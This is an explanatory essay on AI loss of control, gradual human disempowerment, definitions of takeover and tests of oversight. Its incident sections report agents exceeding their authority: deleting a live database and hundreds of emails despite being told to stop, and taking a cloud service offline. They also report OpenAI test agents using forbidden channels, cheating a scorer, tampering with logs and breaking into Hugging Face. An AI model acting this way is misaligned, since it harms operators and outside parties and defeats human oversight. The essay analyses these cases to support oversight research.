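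The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, including within the riskiest topics. The data cannot show whether this happened because Claude changed, because different people started using it or giving feedback, or because users became more willing to discuss their problems.

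Users gave conversations with this potential more thumbs up than average. Users who showed signs of having acted against their own values gave much lower ratings, but those who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still approved of the conversations, presumably because they hadn't noticed. A company that trains its models on users' immediate reactions could encourage the problem. But in a test on 360 artificial prompts, a standard scoring model of the kind used in training neither encouraged nor discouraged such answers much.

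The study covers private chats, one at a time, and its definition mostly excludes lost skills, so it doesn't measure what happened to the purchasing manager. For example, Sharma and colleagues don't count someone as disempowered if they can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. A firm could likewise forget how to buy boxes without the study counting any of its conversations with an agent as a problem. The low rates are therefore weak evidence against a wider loss of control, and the rising trend is weak evidence for it.

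### How a whole society might lose influence

Kulveit and colleagues extend the worry from single firms to the economy, culture and the state. Their argument for gradual disempowerment does not assume that AI systems plot or that people seize power. It has six premises.

1. Institutions broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will. Ordinary markets reliably supply coffee, and other markets have traded in human beings.
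2. People keep institutions serving them partly on purpose, by voting and by choosing what to buy, and partly because institutions cannot run without them. Workers receive about 60% of US national income, and consumer spending is about 70% of it. States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and soldiers and officials can refuse orders. Even a harmful ideology needs living people to spread it.
3. If AI does this work, institutions need people less, and people's deliberate control weakens as well. A strike achieves little if machines can replace the strikers. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies has less reason to listen to other taxpayers.
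4. Where institutions already reward results that are bad for people, AI may pursue those results more effectively. Companies already test which content is hardest to stop watching, for example, and AI could search for it faster.
5. The economy, culture and the state influence each other, so a loss of human influence in one can spread. Tobacco companies used their money to shape both laws and public attitudes for decades.
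6. If all three drift away from what people want, people could lose the ability to direct resources or events, and eventually perhaps to meet their basic needs.

People could lose influence while getting richer. Suppose an economy grows tenfold, from 100 to 1,000, while workers' share of it falls from 60% to 10%. Their income rises from 60 to 100, so they can buy two thirds more, but their spending now directs a tenth of the economy, down from more than half. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and materials.

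The fifth premise matters because, without it, one institution might repair the damage in another. For example, if workers lose their wages, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. But citizens would then depend on the state for their living, and the state would no longer need their taxes. The payments would solve the economic problem, but they would also make it more important, and harder, for citizens to keep control of the government.

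It is hard to test how much being needed by institutions protects people, because no society has ever done without human work. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that states have committed genocide while they still needed workers and soldiers, so being needed is not enough to protect people on its own. It may not always be necessary either. Many countries look after retired people who no longer work or fight, although most of them can vote and have children who work.

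It is also unclear whether the loss would be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that people could keep formal authority after losing effective influence, but counts them as permanently disempowered only if they also have no realistic way to restore that influence. Most of the incentives that Kulveit and colleagues describe explain why people's influence might fall. Their argument that it could not recover rests mainly on the fifth premise and on the possibility that states would use AI to prevent protest.

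Parts of the argument are older. In 2019 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warned of a "slow-rolling catastrophe" in which machine learning makes society better at getting whatever it can measure. A police force, for instance, might reduce reported crime without making anyone safer. In 2021 Andrew Critch described a "production web" of automated companies that trade mostly with each other, an idea he and Stuart Russell returned to in 2023. Each company automates to keep up and prefers partners that respond as quickly as it does, until the companies no longer need people as workers or customers. Kulveit and colleagues add an account of how culture and the state might fail to correct this.

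In 2024, Critch estimated a 50% chance that, after AI with general human-level abilities arrives, people would gradually cede control in a way that leads to extinction. This estimate is his personal judgement and can't be derived from the six premises.

### Objections and replies

Good agents might help people keep control. The manager's agent could warn her that nobody at the firm can buy boxes without its help any more, and a voter's agent could explain a 2,000-page bill. This is an objection to the third premise, because people's deliberate influence might grow even as institutions need them less. Kulveit and colleagues themselves propose AI delegates that would argue for people's interests.

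They reply that making each agent faithful to its user is not enough. If the manager keeps two buyers as a precaution and her rivals don't, she alone bears the cost, however good the warning was. Agents might help firms agree on common limits, which would solve this problem if the firms kept to them. But someone also has to want an agent that keeps handing decisions back. Sharma and colleagues found that people often approve of an assistant that decides for them, so a company competing for users may see little reason to offer one that doesn't.

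Another objection is that owners and voters keep legal control. However many agents a company or a ministry uses, shareholders can replace the board and voters can replace the government. This objection also challenges the third premise, that such rights lose force when institutions no longer need people. The purchasing manager's case supports the premise, since her right to refuse an order no longer affects what the firm buys. Similarly, voters could elect politicians who rely on AI to tell them what the law says and how to change it.

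As an example of owners losing power, Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that England's landed aristocrats were rich at the start of the industrial revolution and still lost power to entrepreneurs. The example shows that owners can fall behind in a fast-growing economy, but not that they lose control of what they own, and the entrepreneurs who overtook the aristocrats were human. Legal ownership also gives little protection to people who own almost nothing and live on their wages.

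Voters' position can be compared to that of citizens in oil-funded states, whose governments can often ignore them because they don't need their taxes. Norway is an exception. It was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so established institutions can survive the loss of one kind of dependence on citizens. But the Norwegian state still needs Norwegian officials, soldiers and workers, so its history cannot show what would happen if a state stopped needing all of them.

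In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that these scenarios leave out resistance. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that worsens the loss of influence but none that slows it. He expects people to interpret what is happening, organise and fight back, as they have with earlier technologies. The objection mainly challenges the fifth premise, since a population losing its economic power might use politics to recover it before companies capture the government.

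Kulveit and colleagues expect resistance to fail often. Limiting AI would mean giving up some of its benefits, so firms would have a reason to evade the limits, and countries that refused them could grow faster. Some organisations are already pushing back against agents, as Amazon did when it blocked Muse. But Amazon was protecting its own shop, so resistance need not give ordinary people more control. Jedlička doesn't promise a good outcome either. He thinks conflict over AI could itself cause the most serious disruption, and he offers his historical comparisons as guides rather than proof.

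Institutions may also have time to adapt. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that powerful technologies spread over decades, because organisations must change how they work before they can use them well. The third premise depends on AI replacing most human work before institutions find other ways to stay accountable, and slow adoption would make that less likely. American firms have so far made limited use of AI, mostly to help workers with their tasks, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view quite well.

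Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't require rapid change. Slow adoption would give people longer to respond, but they would still have to notice the problem and agree to bear the cost of fixing it. Even if adoption is slow on average, some institutions may have very little time. Germany's social courts, for example, were dealing with a surge of urgent applications before ministers had agreed on a response.

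## How can integration be told apart from takeover?

To tell integration from takeover, an inspector would have to find out what the people at a firm could still do without the agent. Two firms could buy all their boxes through the same agent and have identical order books. At one, the manager could drop the agent next week and have her staff place the orders. At the other, the last buyer has left and only the provider has records of which suppliers deliver on time. The firms' accounts would not show this difference.

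Researchers disagree about what to look for when distinguishing integration from takeover. Some definitions of takeover require that an AI system seize power, while some definitions of loss of control require only that people can no longer achieve their goals.

### What counts as takeover or loss of control

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) uses "AI takeover" for cases in which AI systems actively seize power and disempower humanity in doing so. He warns against assuming that if AI systems gain power, people must lose it.

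The shortcut mixes up two kinds of power: power-to, the capacity to do a wide range of things, and power-over, the ability to make someone do what they otherwise wouldn't. Illegitimate power over people always disempowers them, but one party's power-to can grow without anyone losing. A researcher who cures cancer may become rich while everyone else becomes healthier. Most arguments that AI systems will seek power are about power-to, because money and technology help with almost any goal. The mixer firm's agent can get twelve quotes in the time a buyer needed for one, but this alone gives it no power over the purchasing manager.

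Bales describes three ways in which people could still lose out:

- **Domination:** AI systems have illegitimate power over people.
- **Incapacitation:** people can no longer build a good life, for instance because they can't get food or shelter.
- **Disenfranchisement:** humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

Humanity could be disenfranchised without being incapacitated, for example if people lived well on Earth while AI systems ran the rest of the galaxy.

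Bales argues that the worst outcomes mostly require AI systems with very broad goals. A trading system whose goal is always to make more money, with no limit on when or how, could use nearly any resource. A system that only has to advise on a single trade in the next minute would gain nothing toward that goal by running a country. Systems also have a reason to control people only while people can do useful work for them or threaten them, although a system whose goals required people's land could harm them without controlling anybody. Bales finds the existing arguments for expecting systems with such broad goals speculative, and he guesses that AI won't seek power insatiably.

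The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh sorts existential risks from AI by how they arrive. A decisive risk is a sudden, overwhelming event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An accumulative risk builds up through many smaller harms that weaken society until it can't withstand a further shock. Gradual disempowerment is closer to the accumulative kind, though it can happen without a final shock.

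*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar distinction in the International AI Safety Report, between passive and active loss of control. In passive loss of control, people hand over important decisions because they trust AI systems or face competition, and the decisions become too complex or opaque to oversee. In active loss of control, AI systems get around human oversight or oppose it. The purchasing manager who approves 200 orders a month and looks into ten is losing control passively.

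For Uuk and colleagues, control is lost when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer what a system does. They also cite a scale by Stix and colleagues that grades loss of control by how much harm results and how hard it is to interrupt. A "deviation" does little harm and is easy to stop. A "bounded" loss of control is serious but can be stopped, and a "strict" one is serious and hard to stop.

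*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control in terms of what people want rather than what AI does. People have control when they can set goals that are attainable but not guaranteed, and can reliably achieve them. For example, a farmer who wants to eat but can't cook will go hungry despite a great harvest.

Their definition has four requirements, illustrated here with the mixer firm's supply of boxes. The firm must be able to set and change its goals, for example by keeping eight weeks of stock instead of six. It needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting, so that someone or something notices low stock, chooses a supplier and places an order. It must have enough capacity to deal with disruptions, such as a fire at a supplier's factory. Finally, the goals of its parts must be compatible, which they would not be if an agent pursued low prices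 and neglected punctuality.

On this view, people can lose control without any AI gaining it. If purchasing agents send box makers so many requests that the makers stop answering small customers, the jam maker loses control of her box supply, even though no agent controls what she buys. Chin and colleagues add that control always depends on whose control is meant and at what level. The manager may no longer control which supplier gets an order but still control how much the firm spends.

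This definition's breadth makes it useful for noticing harm but a poor test of takeover. The jam maker would lose control in the same way if a flood closed the box factories. Takeover, in the narrower sense, requires someone or something to take control without consent and prevent people from getting it back.

### If AI systems gain power lawfully

The hardest case for that narrower sense is AI systems that own property, trade, and perhaps hold office, and acquire most of the world's wealth and influence without breaking a law. Some people call this a takeover because AI systems end up with the power, and treat whether it is bad as a separate question. Others reserve the word for force and lawbreaking, and think a voluntary transfer could be harmless or even good.

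*Consider granting AIs freedom* makes a practical case for the lawful route. It argues that AI systems with no legitimate way to pursue their goals would have a reason to deceive people and evade human control, and that mistrust would escalate on both sides as a result. The argument doesn't depend on whether AI systems can suffer. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein compare humans and AI systems that want different things to rival nations, whose competition can turn violent. They see legal rights for AI as a way to make people safer.

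Bales gives this view some support. An AI system that used force would risk retaliation from people, who could call on other AI systems for help. It might get the same labour through trade at less risk, and trade would also give both sides more to lose from a later conflict. But he cites research which found that trading with many partners can increase a country's risk of war, because the country depends less on peace with any one of them. An AI system with many trading partners might likewise have little to lose from a conflict with one group of people.

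One objection is that people can consent to every deal without consenting to the result. Suppose a company run by AI systems buys the twelve box makers one at a time, at prices each owner is glad to accept. After the last sale, the mixer firm has to pay whatever the company charges, although it took no part in the sales. A human monopolist could do the same, but would face competition laws that people wrote and can change. If AI systems also wrote the laws, that remedy might disappear.

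Giving AI systems rights could also remove their reason to keep the peace. A moderately powerful AI system might use its property and contracts to become so powerful that it no longer feared people or gained anything from trading with them. It could then legally buy farmland for other purposes and leave people unable to feed themselves. Those who favour a lawful transfer reply that this outcome would not count as peaceful, because they mean a transfer in which people keep their rights and a decent life. This reply clarifies their goal but doesn't explain what would make AI systems comply with it.

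Even the concept of domination doesn't clearly separate integration from takeover. Bales considers an AI system that gains power over people by paying them to work. On the reading he prefers, power is legitimate only if it is used in order to benefit the people under it. The system then dominates its workers, because it hires them for its own ends. On a looser reading, well-paid workers aren't dominated, because they do benefit. Bales also suggests that if AI systems had moral status and greatly outnumbered people, a society in which they had most of the influence might be just. It wouldn't follow that people should choose to create such a society.

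The purchase of the box makers isn't a takeover in the narrower sense, since every owner agreed to sell. But the mixer firm has lost its alternatives, and it had no say in the purchase.

### Five tests

These definitions don't specify what an inspector should check in a particular office or firm. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) comes closer, with six conditions for judging an AI system that governs people: legitimacy, accountability, the possibility of correction, freedom from domination, limited scope, and resilience. Combining these conditions with the work on control and on actual incidents suggests five tests. Nobody has tried these five tests together, so they work better as a checklist than as a measuring instrument.

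**Did someone grant the authority, and did the agent keep within its scope?** Rost requires that an institution receive only the powers it needs, with safeguards against their gradual expansion. It is usually easy to find out whether someone gave permission, but permissions can spread to tasks that nobody had in mind. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from December 2025, when Amazon assigned its coding agent Kiro to fix a bug. Kiro inherited access that was genuine but meant for an engineer, and so bypassed a rule that two people must sign off changes to live systems. It deleted and rebuilt part of the system, which took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

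**Who can change the goals?** This test comes from Chin and colleagues, who stress that people must be able to reset goals as well as set them at the start. The purchasing manager can rewrite her agent's instructions but not its training. She could apply the test by telling the agent to put punctuality ahead of price and seeing whether its choices change.

**Can people withdraw the authority, and how hard is it to do so?** Rost says that identifiable people must have the power to withdraw it, and that using this power must not require abilities they lack. His historical example is the Roman dictator, whom the Senate could appoint in an emergency for at most six months. In 458 BC Cincinnatus resolved a military crisis in sixteen days and then resigned. The arrangement relied on a community that expected the dictator to step down and could punish him if he didn't.

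The cost matters because a right to withdraw is worth little if nobody can afford to use it.

Users of today's agents often have few choices between full delegation and shutting the agent down. Wang and colleagues studied 695 publicly reported incidents and found 81 in which users couldn't easily pause, redirect or restrict an agent. In 42, an attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a human failed. A director at Meta who works on AI alignment watched an agent delete messages from her inbox and repeatedly told it to stop. It continued until she got to her computer and ended the program, and by then it had deleted more than 200 emails.

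Rules given in advance can fail too. A company founder told Replit's coding agent not to make any changes, and it deleted his live database. An agent may follow other instructions over a written ban, but it can't delete a database if the system doesn't give it permission to. Users would benefit from limiting an agent's permissions, such as by letting it read files but not delete them, or by allowing only actions that someone can reverse.

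The incidents can't show how often this happens, because they come from public reports of failures, and an agent that stops when told to is unlikely to be reported.

**Can the people affected contest a decision?** Rost takes this question from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree if someone can interfere with them arbitrarily, even if it never happens. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's highest court let judges use COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk that an offender will commit another crime. The court required warnings about the program's limits, but the developer kept the method secret. Defendants could appeal their sentences, but they couldn't examine how COMPAS had produced their scores.

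**Do the overseers know enough to judge?** Rost mainly argues that systems of government assume rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. He separates reasoning that is hidden from reasoning that people couldn't follow even if they saw all of it. The reasoning of COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, was only hidden. Rost's concern about incomprehensible reasoning applies to a hypothetical superintelligent institution, but ordinary overseers can also fail to understand a system's reasoning because they lack time or training.

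### A software project built and checked by agents

Ferris and Bonilla (2026) studied an overseer of this kind in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*. She had no formal training in software engineering but used coding agents to build a system that handles scheduling, payroll and note-taking for a healthcare practice. The researchers interviewed her twice and compared her account with six months of project records.

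She described each feature and approved a plan before an agent wrote the code. A separate agent, which couldn't see the first one's conversation, reviewed the code. She then tried the change herself in a private test version. Nothing went live without her approval, and the agents had no access to the live data. They could suggest lessons for a rulebook that later sessions would read, but she decided which ones to keep. She therefore controlled the lasting changes, even though she couldn't have written the code.

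She could judge a web page by using it, but she couldn't see whether a backup would work, so she relied on automated checks, several of which misled her. Some monitors confirmed that steps in the backup process had happened, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running and reported no failure. Another report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had produced a result, so if ten checks out of a hundred never ran and the other ninety passed, it would show 100%.

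In the worst incident, a monitor treated legitimate long-running work as a fault and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the practice's operations. A monitor that could only send her a warning would have caused a false alarm instead.

She learned to test the checks by deliberately causing the faults they were supposed to catch. Ferris and Bonilla compared her checks with 84 items from outside security standards and found that the checks covered 69 of them, or 82%. They caution that this doesn't show the system was secure. The study covers only one person, who had helped create both the software and the process for checking it. The reviewing agents also came from the same family of models as the one that wrote the code, so they may have been prone to missing the same faults.

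### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and data. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into its systems during a test.

OpenAI had authorised a limited exercise to evaluate the cybersecurity abilities of several models, with some of their usual safeguards reduced, in environments meant to keep them off the internet. The models communicated through channels they weren't allowed to use, exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure, got onto the internet, and compromised parts of OpenAI's own research systems as well as Hugging Face's. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that a research model used only inside the company was mainly responsible.

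OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine how the agents had behaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report on a total of six days' work at OpenAI's premises. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) says that about 1,200 agents in separate environments used an unsanctioned message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they had a general way to cheat on the test. They then worked together for days to get the scoring program to accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs.

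Wijk and colleagues report that about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and thought its main purpose was to understand how the scorer worked. The agents don't seem to have sought lasting control of OpenAI or Hugging Face, but they acted far outside what OpenAI had authorised and without any authorisation from Hugging Face.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found four days later that its own agents had probably carried it out, and moved to contain them. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials involved, Hugging Face had already done so. It had cut off this access before OpenAI knew whom its agents had attacked. OpenAI (2026) made its part in the incident public on 21 July.

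Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. The behaviour first appeared in May, more than two months before the attack on Hugging Face, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* (2026). OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security.

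OpenAI plans stricter network controls, a central incident-response process, and monitoring of the reasoning that models write out as they work. It also says that its product safeguards would have flagged the attack as unsafe. That may be true, but OpenAI is judging its own safeguards, and they weren't in place for this test.

The outside investigation can't settle how much OpenAI should have known. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. The public depends mainly on the company's account of the earlier warnings. The independent evidence for that week is better, because the investigators say OpenAI made no redactions important to their conclusions other than those they note.

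The incident also adds to the research on loss of control. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025 and judged that the evidence made loss of control "weakly plausible", meaning that the evidence pointed towards the risk but had serious weaknesses, not that the risk was small. No study scored highly on whether its findings would hold outside the laboratory. They had two studies of reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing the intended task, and no confirmation that it arises under natural conditions.

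At Hugging Face, an attempt to cheat a test damaged systems outside the test, which is evidence of a kind those studies lacked. But the attempt began in an artificial test with reduced safeguards, and people stopped it. On Stix's scale, it was a deviation or a bounded loss of control, depending on how serious one considers the damage.

### The tests applied to four cases

A hypothetical benefits office offers a useful contrast with Hugging Face. Over eight years, its managers hand one type of claim after another to an agent, always with the ministry's approval. After the last caseworkers leave, no employee can decide a case. Another agent from the same provider decides appeals.

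Independent central banks are a human comparison. Governments give them control over interest rates because politicians are tempted to stimulate the economy before elections.

| Test | Independent central bank | Software project | Hugging Face incident | Benefits office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority granted and scope kept? | Yes, by law and for a limited purpose | Yes, but one monitor had more authority than was safe | No. OpenAI authorised isolated tests, and the agents left them | Yes, at every step |
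| Who can change the goals? | The legislature | The operator | OpenAI set the tasks, but the agents worked to cheat the scorer | The minister on paper, the provider in practice |
| Can people withdraw the authority, and at what cost? | Yes, slowly, through appointments or a new law | Yes, but she would need other agents or a programmer | Yes, but only after the break-in | Only by leaving claims undecided while new staff train |
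| Can affected people contest a decision? | Mostly through elected politicians | Not reported | No. Hugging Face could only defend itself | Only before another agent |
| Do the overseers know enough? | Largely | Yes for what she could try out, less so for backups and audits | Not in time | No |

### Where the tests disagree

The central bank's decisions are deliberately hard to contest. A borrower whose mortgage becomes more expensive can't appeal against the interest rate, and a government that dislikes the rate can't easily dismiss the people who set it. If either could, the bank would lose its independence. So it isn't enough to show a takeover that decisions are hard to contest or authority is hard to withdraw. The bank remains accountable because its task is narrow and its results are public. Legislators, with help from economists, can compare inflation with the target, question the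 bank's leaders and eventually replace them.

Neither AI case with bad results is a takeover in the narrower sense. At Hugging Face, the agents took access without consent but didn't keep it. At the benefits office, nobody took anything without consent, but people can't easily get control back. Still, many claimants would be worse off under the office than Hugging Face was after the break-in, because a company can repair its systems, while the claimants depend on the office every month. Combining the answers into a single score would hide this difference, so it is better to report each answer separately and say who is affected.

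The answers also depend on whose control we mean. The operator of the healthcare software decided what went live, so in an important sense she controlled the project. An employee whose pay the software got wrong would care more about whether anyone could correct the mistake, which the study doesn't cover.

Sometimes a test of whether someone has a power is inconclusive until someone tries to use that power. As long as the purchasing manager and her agent are both trying to buy cheap boxes, the agent behaves the same whether or not she could change its goals. Its past obedience is weak evidence that she could, because her instructions may never have conflicted with what it would have done anyway.

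Several tests can also fail for the same reason. Rost uses the central bank to show how one check can make up for another's failure. If the bank explains itself badly, legislators can still question its leaders, and if the questioning achieves little, they can appoint someone else. He expects these checks to fail together when overseers can no longer evaluate the institution for themselves. The benefits office reaches that point without superintelligence. Taking work back from the agent, hearing an appeal properly and judging the agent's decisions all require a person who can decide a case. When the last such person leaves, the office loses all three safeguards at once, although its organisation chart may still list them separately.

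### How a slow change can pass every yearly check

Suppose the benefits office begins with 60 trained caseworkers and would need 20 to keep urgent payments going if the agent failed. Eight leave each year and nobody replaces them. An inspector visits once a year and approves the changes if the office has lost no more than ten caseworkers since the last visit.

The office passes every time. It has 20 caseworkers after five years, 12 after six and four after seven, and the last four leave in the eighth year. No year looks worse than the one before, but from the sixth year on the office could no longer cope without the agent.

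Rebuilding the staff also takes longer when fewer caseworkers remain. Suppose each caseworker can train two newcomers a year, and each newcomer can train others from the following year. An office with 12 caseworkers left could have 36 a year later. An office with four left would need two years to reach 36, and one with none left would have nobody to train newcomers.

An inspector who compared the office with a fixed minimum of 20 people, instead of with the previous year, would have objected in the sixth year, when the office could still have recovered within a year. This check would also fail if the ministry lowered the minimum whenever the office approached it, or if the inspector counted people who had the job title but hadn't decided a case for years.

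Even an office with no caseworkers could hire some from a neighbouring one, but only if the neighbours haven't made the same change. If every office relies on the others as its reserve, each may pass its own inspection while the country runs out of people who can do the work. The loss would be permanent in the sense of *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* only if people also lost every other realistic way of restoring their influence, and a rich country could probably teach the job again from written rules. Recovery would be harder if the agent had developed its own ways of handling unusual cases and nobody had recorded the reasons, or if claimants had no other income while the new staff trained.

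A more direct test is to switch the agent off for a day and have the staff decide real cases. The operator of the healthcare software did something similar when she caused faults on purpose to see whether her checks would catch them. The test slows payments for a day, and managers have the strongest reason to put it off when they suspect that the staff can no longer decide cases without the agent.

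## Who gains control when agents spread?

When a benefits office has no caseworkers left, control over claims passes largely to the company whose model decides them. Elsewhere, control could pass to the people who use agents, the organisations that deploy them, the platforms agents work on, a government, or a few people at the top of any of these. Most of them would gain power over particular decisions, but only some would gain power over the rules, such as what an agent will refuse to do or which shops it can enter.

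| Who | What they may control | How they gain it | What limits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | The terms of their own purchases, claims and contracts | An agent searches, bargains and fills in forms for them | Weak agents, firms' countermeasures, settings that only the provider can change |
| Deployers | How their organisation does its work, and sometimes what customers' agents choose | Instructions to agents, and text written to sway other people's agents | Dependence on the provider, loss of skilled staff |
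| Providers | What every copy of a model will and won't do | Training, updates and terms of use | Rival providers, very large customers, courts |
| Platforms | Which agents reach which services, and what they see first | Bundling, blocking and ranking | Competition, law, users who leave |
| Governments | The work of the state, and the terms on which companies supply it | Buying power and legislation | Courts, legislatures, suppliers that refuse |
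| Small groups | A whole organisation, without having to persuade its members | Agents that answer only to them | Agents that disobey, rivals, the people they still need |

### Better and worse agents

Users gain control if an agent gets them something they couldn't easily get alone, such as a refund or a lower price. How much they gain depends on the agent. Sharp and colleagues use the term "agentic inequality" for differences in power and outcomes that come from unequal access to agents or from differences in the agents' quality and number.

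The jam maker may have no agent because nobody sells one in her country, or because she can't afford one or finds it too hard to use. If she does have one, it may reason less well than a large buyer's agent, make more mistakes, or lack access to the databases and payment systems it needs. She may also have only one agent where the large buyer runs fifty. Having many agents helps most with hard tasks that they can attempt in several ways at once, and a varied group of weak agents can sometimes outperform a single strong one. But similar agents tend to produce similar ideas, so the fiftieth copy may add very little.

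Sharp and colleagues expect companies to offer basic agents cheaply and charge more for better reasoning and larger fleets. They think this will probably give most people a basic agent but leave access to the most valuable uses unequal. People who can't afford a lawyer or an accountant would depend on their agents most, so they would suffer most when an agent failed.

### What happens when agents bargain for people

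Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment that tested whether a better agent gets its owner a better deal. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees told Claude in short interviews what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what price. Each then got an agent with $100 to spend. The agents advertised goods, haggled and agreed on sales over the office messaging system without consulting their owners, who later met to exchange the goods.

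The researchers ran the market four times. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's best model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. The employees exchanged the goods from one of the all-Opus runs, where the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

People with an Opus agent completed about two more deals each than people with a Haiku agent. When the same item sold in more than one run, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for it on average, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. Each difference was roughly an eighth of the average price, which was about $20. In one run a Haiku agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $38, and in another an Opus agent sold it to the same buyer for $65.

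Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference. Sellers who did so got about $6 more per item, but mostly because they had asked for higher prices to begin with. The model mattered much more than the instructions people gave it.

Participants with the weaker model didn't seem to notice. Participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning fair to both sides. Opus agents' deals scored 4.05 and Haiku agents' deals scored 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what they got with Opus and 11 preferred what they got with Haiku.

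The evidence that people got worse deals is stronger than the evidence that they didn't notice. If all 28 had chosen at random, 17 or more would have picked the Opus run about one time in six, so the result is consistent with no preference but also with a fairly strong one. Participants may also have cared more about which goods they ended up with than about a few dollars. They were spending their employer's money on colleagues' unwanted belongings, and people might look harder at a rent or a salary. On the other hand, they saw the results of all four runs side by side, which probably made differences easier to notice than they would be for a tenant who sees only one rent.

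In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Microsoft, simulated a larger market with agents on both sides. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 restaurants or building contractors. Each customer wanted particular items and features, such as a certain dish and outdoor seating. The customer's agent had to search, ask about anything the listings left out, and pay the cheapest business that met every requirement. A purchase that missed any requirement counted as worthless.

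The leading commercial models, using an ordinary search function, did better for customers than a simple rule of picking the cheapest business with the right items. When the researchers gave the agents the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. Qwen3-14B, a smaller open model, did badly either way, sometimes stopping before it paid or buying things without comparing them. The agent's quality mattered here too, although the market had no human customers to notice the difference. These are all 2025 models, and newer ones may have fewer such faults.

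Every model favoured the first offer to arrive, accepting it between 60% and 100% of the time, so a quick reply could beat a better price. The mixer firm's agent might likewise ask twelve box makers for quotes and buy from the first to answer, in which case the other clerks' work would not even lower the price. Customers also gained less when their agents received 100 search results instead of three, by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4 and by 4% with GPT-4o.

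### Help that used to be expensive

Comparing weak agents with strong ones leaves out the people who had no help before. Rich people could already pay a lawyer to read a contract or an assistant to chase a refund, and an agent could do both for almost anyone. Sharp and colleagues accept that widely available agents could reduce existing disadvantages in this way. They cite studies in which AI tools helped less experienced workers most, but doubt this would continue once agents run whole processes instead of assisting a person.

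For someone who never had a negotiator, the useful comparison is between having an agent and having none. Anthropic didn't include a run in which employees haggled for themselves, so its experiment can't show whether Haiku's users did better or worse than they would have alone. But 46% of participants said they would pay for such a service. More is at stake in the American courts, where many more people without lawyers now reach settlements, although nobody knows how many of them used AI.

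The gap between agents matters more for some tasks than for others. A poor applicant for benefits can still get her money if a richer one has a tidier form. When two sides haggle over a price, though, each gains what the other loses, so nobody's share would change if everyone's agent improved equally. Cheap agents should therefore do more to help people with paperwork than to help them bargain with a company that can afford a better agent.

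### Who keeps the savings

Even a very good agent may not save its user money for long, because firms can change their prices. *How your AI agent may level the playing field against companies*, an opinion column in The Business Times, argues that personal agents threaten "inattention profits", which firms earn from customers who let subscriptions renew, forget their reward points or never ask for a cheaper rate.

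Suppose 100 customers subscribe to the same service. Forty forget to ask for a discount and pay £120 a year. The other 60 ask and pay £90, so the firm's annual revenue is £10,200. Agents then get the discount for 20 of the customers who forgot. Those customers save £600 a year between them, and the firm's revenue falls to £9,600.

The firm raises the lower price to get the £600 back. The 20 customers who still pay £120 bring in £2,400, so the other 80 have to pay £7,800 between them, or £97.50 each.

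| | Each of the 60 attentive customers pays | Each of the 20 with agents pays | Each of the 20 still inattentive pays | Firm's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | £90 | £120 | £120 | £10,200 |
| With agents, prices unchanged | £90 | £90 | £120 | £9,600 |
| After the firm raises the lower price | £97.50 | £97.50 | £120 | £10,200 |

The 20 customers with agents now save £22.50 each, or £450 in total. The 60 attentive customers each pay £7.50 more, which also comes to £450, so they cover the whole saving and the firm loses nothing. If agents eventually reached everybody, all 100 customers would pay £102.

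Competition could change this, depending on what the service costs to provide. If it costs £80 per customer, the firm was making a profit of £2,200. A rival could charge the attentive customers £90 and still make money, so the firm couldn't raise the lower price without losing them. It would have to bear the £600 itself.

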